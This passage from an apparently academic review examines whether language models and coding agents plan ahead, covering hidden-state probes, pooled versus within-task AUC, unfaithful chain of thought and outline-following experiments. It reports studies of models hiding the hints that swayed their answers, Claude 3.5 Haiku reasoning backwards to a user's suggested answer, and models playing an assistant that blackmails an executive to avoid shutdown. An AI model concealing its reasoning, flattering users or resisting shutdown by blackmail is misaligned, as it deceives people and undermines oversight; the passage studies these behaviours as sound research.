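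The paper illustrates the problem with two real tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate. The 20 attempts form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure gets the higher score in 81 pairs and the lower score in one, and the scores tie in the 18 pairs from the same task. With ties counted as half, the predictor's AUC is 0.90. Within either task it is exactly 0.5, because every attempt has the same score.

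In a large benchmark, the comparisons between different tasks swamp the rest. If $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task, the overall score is

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}$$

For Laguna's runs, $w$ is about 0.0007, so going from random guessing to perfect ranking within every task would raise a predictor's pooled AUC by less than 0.0004. Silva and colleagues compare individual hidden states instead of whole runs, so their $w$ will differ, but with hundreds of tasks, most of their pairs must also come from different tasks.

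Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states after one, three, five and ten steps to predict whether the run would succeed. Within a task, the average AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one Qwen configuration did significantly better than chance, at 0.551. The Laguna experiment would probably have detected an AUC of about 0.55 or more, so there may be a weak signal but probably not a strong one.

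They also tried a predictor that used only the number of tokens and steps so far. Across tasks, it beat Laguna's best probe by 0.03 to 0.09 at all four points, but within tasks it was no better than chance. They could also predict the repository and the length of the run so far almost perfectly from the hidden states, and both could help a probe recognise a task.

This considerably weakens the case for long-range planning but doesn't directly refute it. The new probes predicted the final result of a run from its first ten steps, while Silva and colleagues predicted the state of the program a fixed distance ahead. The researchers also left out Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens, so the remaining Laguna runs probably overlap little with the long runs in the main look-ahead experiment. Information specific to a run seems to appear later. Within a task, features of the transcript such as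 message lengths and error messages scored near chance early on but reached 0.656 on complete runs. By then, a failing agent may have left visible signs of trouble, which the hidden states would reflect whether or not the agent had a plan.

The comparison within tasks also cannot detect a plan that the model forms every time it attempts a task. Such a plan will not distinguish the model's successes from its failures, which may depend on details that vary by chance. A result near 0.5 therefore shows only that the probe has not detected a plan specific to the run, and the agent may still have a plan.

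A cleaner test could use hidden states from before an agent's first edit. The probe would predict whether that edit will pass the tests. Because all these states have the same current label, the probe couldn't use that label to predict the result. Researchers would compare only runs of the same task after the same number of steps.

### Correctness before and after the code exists

Similar doubts apply to models that write a whole program at once. Di Cicco's probe on Qwen3-4B used the last token of the prompt, where the hidden state is identical for every attempt at the same problem. A probe at that token can only estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem, and can't distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. Di Cicco sampled only one first attempt at each problem, so his data can't show whether the probe's estimate matches how often the model succeeds.

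Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how much more information the hidden states contain once the program is written. He trained probes on the first and last tokens of four models' responses to LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that call software libraries. The scores are AUCs.

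| Model | LiveCodeBench, first token | LiveCodeBench, last token | BigCodeBench, first token | BigCodeBench, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Most of what a probe can detect at the last token is thus already detectable at the first. A probe that recognises hard problems would produce the same pattern, even if the model had not settled the program by its first token. This is because the scores mix comparisons within and across problems, and the problem is the same at both tokens. Combining the two tokens brought no consistent gain, which also suggests that the probes detect much the same information at both.

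The pattern also doesn't hold in every model. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models with about seven billion parameters. The first token was the least informative of four positions in two of them, but fairly informative in the third.

Even probes given the finished program struggle to distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two models to judge their own programs and trained probes on the hidden states. They then tested the predictors on a different programming language. The AUCs were 0.67 to 0.81 across problems, but only 0.58 to 0.64 within a problem. The predictors also transferred between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, largely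 because they identified problems that the model tends to fail. The transfer between benchmarks that Silva and colleagues found therefore does not rule out the difficulty explanation.

The trained predictors did better in one case, reaching 0.69 to 0.78 within a problem when GPT-OSS-20B's programs were in the language the predictors had been trained on. Hidden states can therefore contain some information about whether a particular finished program is right, but the model's output probabilities may contain as much. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder assigned to its own programs separated correct ones from incorrect ones slightly better than a probe did (AUC 0.703 versus 0.677). That comparison used only problems on which the model had both passed and failed.

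It is also doubtful that these probes measure a single stable property, correctness. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tried 576 ways of finding a direction in the hidden states that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. It scored each direction by how often it picked out the correct program among four candidates for the same task. Because the candidates share a task, its difficulty can't help distinguish them, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

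The best configuration depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, averaging the hidden states over the whole program worked best, with 71% to 77% correct choices across four models. On the simpler HumanEval problems, averaging did worse than using only the last token. When the researchers found the direction using invented tasks and then tested it on BigCodeBench, the share of correct choices, averaged over all methods and models, fell to 22%.

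They then looked for a direction using pairs of programs that differed by a single bug. On BigCodeBench, this direction separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy, but using it to choose among candidates gave the right one only 19.6% of the time. Recognising a small fault in a good solution is evidently different from judging independent attempts. Each of the original pairs had contained the benchmark's reference solution and a model's failed attempt, so differences in style may explain part of the earlier success. If what a probe measures as correctness changes this much between sets of finished programs, its prediction about an unwritten program is even harder to interpret.

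### Testing whether the agent uses the signal

Silva and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, and they acknowledge that their probes can't show whether an agent uses the information when it edits. They suggest steering an agent along a probe's direction and measuring the effect on the next edit.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for directions related to correct code, and found one that was causally necessary for writing correct programs. That is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but a model might need such a direction at every token, perhaps to keep track of the task. The direction would be evidence of a plan only if changing it early, and then leaving the model alone, altered a specific later part of the program.

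Campos and colleagues found that part of a model's hidden state can control its verdict on a program without reliably representing whether the program is correct. They gave a model a finished program, asked whether it was correct, and recorded its answer, "Yes" or "No". They then searched for a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controlled this answer. In some layers of GPT-OSS-20B, copying that part from one program's run into another's produced the intended answer 91% to 95% of the time. But in the same layers, after a change of programming language, a probe on those six dimensions predicted whether the answer was right no better than a probe on random dimensions. The intervention changed only a judgement about existing code, so it doesn't show whether a model represents a program before writing it.

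Steering an agent towards or away from "this will pass" would have a similar problem, because strong steering away from it could lower the pass rate simply by making the agent work badly. A more specific target, such as which file the agent will edit, would be easier to interpret. Suppose two runs of the same task later edit different files. Before either agent has mentioned the file it will edit, researchers could copy hidden states from the first run into the second. If the second agent then edited the first agent's file, the copied states would contain something close to a choice of where to make the change. As in other patching experiments, a null result would be weak evidence against a plan.

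A useful first check, which needs no access to hidden states, would be to restart an agent many times from the same transcript at step 10. If the continuations agreed on the file, or on success or failure, no more often than separate runs of the task do, then nothing the agent had done or computed by step 10 would have determined the result. If they agreed much more often, the steps at which agreement rose would be good places to try the patching experiment.

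## How can a real plan be told apart from an explanation made up afterwards?

A coding agent often explains an edit before making it. The explanation may describe how the agent chose the edit, or it may only be plausible text that suits an edit the agent would have made anyway. Researchers can make a similar mistake after seeing a finished program, because they can usually find some internal feature that seems to anticipate it and call that feature a plan. Either account is a post-hoc rationalisation if it fits the output but does not describe what caused it. Detecting the model's rationalisations and avoiding the researcher's require different experiments.

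### Reasoning that leaves out its cause

Experiments on whether a model gives false accounts of its reasoning usually use hints. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 biased prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

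Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

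These rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 runs gave rates spanning 12.9 percentage points. Mentioning a hint is also an imperfect sign of using it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may bring up a hint only to compare it with its answer at the end, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

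Young used a keyword search and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress them, but final answers are usually much shorter than the thinking, so they leave out much of it anyway.

Models can also misreport reasoning that is in their thinking. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a passage into a model's thinking that told it to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein, and gave a reason. As the title indicates, these passages influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose the influence.

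None of these experiments shows when a model settled on its answer. A model can also give a false explanation of its answer without concealing a plan, just as it can misjudge the answer's length without having planned a different length.

### A calculation done backwards

Researchers at Anthropic found a case in which the order of events is clearer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which multiplied by 5 is 4.

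The researchers traced the 0.8 to features for the suggested answer and for the coming multiplication by 5. Together these activated a feature for 4 divided by 5. Suppressing any of these groups of features made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working led to the new one instead. In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, Haiku reached the correct answer regardless of the suggested one.

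This is a clear case of backward planning, because Haiku's 0.8 was useful only for arriving at 4. Nainani and colleagues' procedure would still classify it as "can't say", because the 4 was in the prompt. That rule seems too strict here, since the prompt contained neither 0.8 nor an instruction to divide. However, this is a single artificial example, and the researchers say they already had a clear guess about what they would find.

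### Is a made-up reason evidence of a plan?

Maar and colleagues argue that rationalising is itself evidence of implicit planning. A reader's comment on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a forum post about the Haiku research, similarly calls faked reasoning a special case of planning ahead. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A hint leads the model to an answer it would not otherwise have given.
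2. The chain of thought supports this answer with reasons that did not produce it.
3. The model must therefore have had the answer in mind before it wrote the reasons.
4. This early representation caused the answer, which is forward planning, and shaped the reasons, which is backward planning.

The hint experiments support the first step and, less securely, the second. The third is the weakest. It is trivially true in the sense that the model has processed the suggested answer in the prompt, but a model can represent B as what a professor thinks without being set to answer B.

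A hint could also work gradually. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied 40 questions on which a hint made a version of DeepSeek-R1 at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence, pasted the part before the cut into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump.

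Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions, such as which fact to recall, and that the reasoning is biased but genuine. But the gradual rise doesn't rule out an early choice. A model that had already chosen its answer could still argue for it one point at a time, and the pasted text would show only how strong the argument had become. A better test would leave the hint in the prompt and rerun the model from the start. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in every run, so if the answer varies between runs, that state can't have fixed it.

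A more direct test of the third step is to look for the answer in the hidden states before the reasoning begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* for five small Gemma and Qwen models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probe used the hidden state at the last token before the chain of thought. The table gives averages over the five models.

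| Question | AUC of the probe | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Is the behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The probes did more than predict the correct answer. Gemma 2 2B got about 23% of the anachronism questions wrong, yet its probe reached 0.997, so the probe must have predicted most of the mistakes too. But those mistakes might follow from some obvious cue in the question, which a text-only predictor could also use.

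Cox and colleagues also replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers. The result shows only that the models don't need the written reasoning, though the researchers take it as evidence that the models form the answer before reasoning. With the question still in the prompt, a model can work out the answer from scratch when it has to give one.

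The fourth step needs causal evidence. Cox and colleagues steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed more answers than equally strong steering in random directions. It sometimes changed the reasoning as well. In one question about sport, a steered model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then drew the conclusion that followed from that claim. In other cases, the reasoning remained correct but the model gave an answer that did not follow from it.

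Both patterns can arise without a plan. The direction seems to represent general concepts such as "impossible", so steering along it may make the model more likely to write false premises, which then lead to a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues reply that this can't explain the answers that don't follow from the reasoning. But they steered at every token, including the answer, so the steering may have changed those answers directly. Both effects could easily occur together. Stopping the steering before the answer would remove the direct effect, and steering only at the last token before the reasoning would test for an early commitment.

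Answers that don't follow from the model's reasoning are also poor evidence for Maar and colleagues' argument. If a model writes sound reasons for "no" and then answers "yes", its reasoning did not lead up to its answer. The model may have been committed to "yes" all along, but it did not plan backward from that answer.

How far the argument applies also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. As the models reasoned, a probe predicted the final answer, and a separate language model judged whether the text so far indicated one. On MMLU, which has fairly easy questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved as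 the reasoning went on.

When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. So on easy questions, the model seems able to give its answer before it writes most of the reasoning. The gap between the probe and the text is harder to interpret, because the prompt discouraged the judging model from working out the answer. If it had been free to solve the question, it might have predicted the answer as early as the probe did.

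Maar and colleagues' argument therefore works best for easy questions, where a model often has an answer before it starts explaining. A rationalisation alone does not show that the model chose its answer beforehand, because a biased model can also reach its answer while writing the explanation. Even where the argument works, the plan is a choice between a few options, far less than an outline of a summary or program.

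### Does the text follow a written outline?

Suppose a model reads a document $x$, writes an outline $b$ and then writes a summary $y$. *Socratic Pretraining* (2022) describes this as drawing the outline from $P(b\mid x)$ and the summary from $P(y\mid b,x)$. The summary may match the outline because the model follows the outline, or because it picked out the same facts from the document both times. To tell which, an experimenter has to keep the document the same, swap in a different outline $b'$, and check whether the summary changes to match it.

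Work on summarisation has mostly used such edits to give people control. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022) trains models to write a list of questions and answers before the summary. It presents the list as an explanation of the summary, on the grounds that errors in the list carry over into the summary. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) lets users edit the plan and get a new summary, but its developers built a separate model for this, with plans made only of questions. Editing the plan changes the summary in such systems partly because of this training, so we can infer little from it about how a general-purpose model treats its own outline.

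*Poison Valleys* (2026) reports an experiment on program repair that comes closer to a swap. Researchers inserted a failure-prone approach into either the hypothesis that precedes a repair or the implementation plan.

| Repair task | Failures with the bad approach in the hypothesis | Failures with it in the plan | Difference after balancing the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersistQueue | 21.9% | 54.7% | 32.2 points |
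| Dijkstra | 53.4% | 83.0% | 28.9 points |

Once the bad approach was in the plan, adding it to the hypothesis as well raised the failure rate by only 6.3 and 2.2 points. The plan evidently influenced the repair much more than the hypothesis did. But a bad plan could also cause failures just by confusing the model, so to show that the programs followed the plan, researchers would need to check whether the failed ones used the planted approach.

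Agents also follow plans for how to work, but often less closely than their behaviour suggests. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of coding agents built on four models. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers scored each run by

$$PC=(PPC\cdot POC\cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

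where $PPC$ is the share of planned phases that appear, $POC$ is the share in the right order, and $PPF$ falls below 1 if the agent adds other phases. For example, an agent that goes through all four phases and no others, but reproduces the bug before it looks at the code, has a $POC$ of 3/4 and a total score of 0.91.

Liu and colleagues then removed or changed the plan. Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through the four phases in roughly the standard order. When the plan left out only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still included it in some runs, though less consistently than with no plan. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small kept to its usual order. Its high compliance with the standard plan therefore came largely from a habit learned in training that happened to match the plan.

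The plan had some influence. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it, and reminding them of it every five steps raised their success rates. But editing the plan can also cause problems unrelated to whether a model follows it. After the researchers removed the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 runs, and many of these ended early.

In long texts, the influence of an outline may fade. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports that adherence to the chapter plan was 73.1% in the first chapter and kept falling in later ones. Distance may not be the only reason, because the first chapter's plan came directly from the plan for the whole book, while the others came from a later stage.

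Researchers can also insert a mistake into a model's reasoning instead of replacing a whole plan. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) did this with 12 reasoning models on seven tasks, including writing code. An output counted as faithful only if the reasoning and answer agreed with each other both with and without the mistake, and the mistake changed at least one of them. By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer disagreed, and the failures were concentrated in mathematics and code. However, the definition also seems to count a model as unfaithful if it openly corrects the mistake and keeps its original answer, as a careful programmer would.

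An edit to an outline may have no effect because it looks out of place. Macar and colleagues tested this with models playing a company's AI assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. They inserted sentences that should discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. For summaries, researchers could therefore sample many outlines from the model and swap in one with a different order, rather than writing their own.

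The same study also compared stated plans with stated motives. The researchers regenerated the reasoning until a given idea no longer appeared. Removing sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the final decision, while removing sentences that set out a plan had more. A model's written plan can therefore guide what it does even when its stated motive has almost no influence.

### When the researcher supplies the plan

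Researchers often look for a plan by working backwards from a finished output, as Nainani and colleagues did with Gemma's programs. The search is so wide that some candidates may pass by luck. If researchers test $N$ groups of features, and each has a probability $p$ of passing by chance, the probability of at least one false plan is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

if the tests are independent. With 100 groups and a 2% chance each, this comes to 87%. Trying several strengths on each group, as Nainani and colleagues do, raises the chance that a given group passes.

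Labelling the features by hand adds a further risk. A feature that promotes a word may stand for something broader, such as the start of a loop, but a researcher who knows the output will naturally label the feature with the word that appears there. Labelling the features before seeing the output prevents this mistake.

Strong suppression can make a wrong label look right by damaging the model. In the experiments of Cox and colleagues, random steering changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model had begun to guess between two options. In free text, a damaged model could continue in many ways, and hardly any would contain the supposedly planned word, so the word's disappearance is almost certain and is very weak evidence of a plan. Nainani and colleagues exclude obvious nonsense, but they may miss slighter damage that leads the model to write an easier program.

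The most effective way to tell a real plan from an explanation made up afterwards is to record a prediction before the model writes. Researchers can use one set of prompts to choose the features, layer and strength, then record what they expect on new prompts. The prediction should include what the model will write instead. "The function will use a loop and still pass its tests" is a much stronger test than "the function will no longer call `sort`", because general damage to the model is unlikely to make the first prediction come true. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which turns a hidden state into text, would make it easy to record a suspected plan in advance.

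A control with random features shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance itself. Cox and colleagues used a new random direction for each question, with the same length as the probe's direction and at right angles to it. Such directions may be too weak a comparison. The larger models were less sensitive to them, which made the probe's direction look better by comparison even though it was no more effective than in the smaller models. A stricter control would use features that are active on the same prompt and affect the next word just as much, but are unrelated to the suspected plan.

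Even a feature that passes these tests may only make a word more likely, without the model using it to prepare for that word. To test for backward planning, researchers need to predict the intermediate steps. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test does this loosely for rhyming lines, but Haiku's calculation allows a much more exact prediction. If the prompt had suggested 3 instead of 4, a model working backwards should have given the cosine as 0.6, which the researchers could have predicted before running the model.
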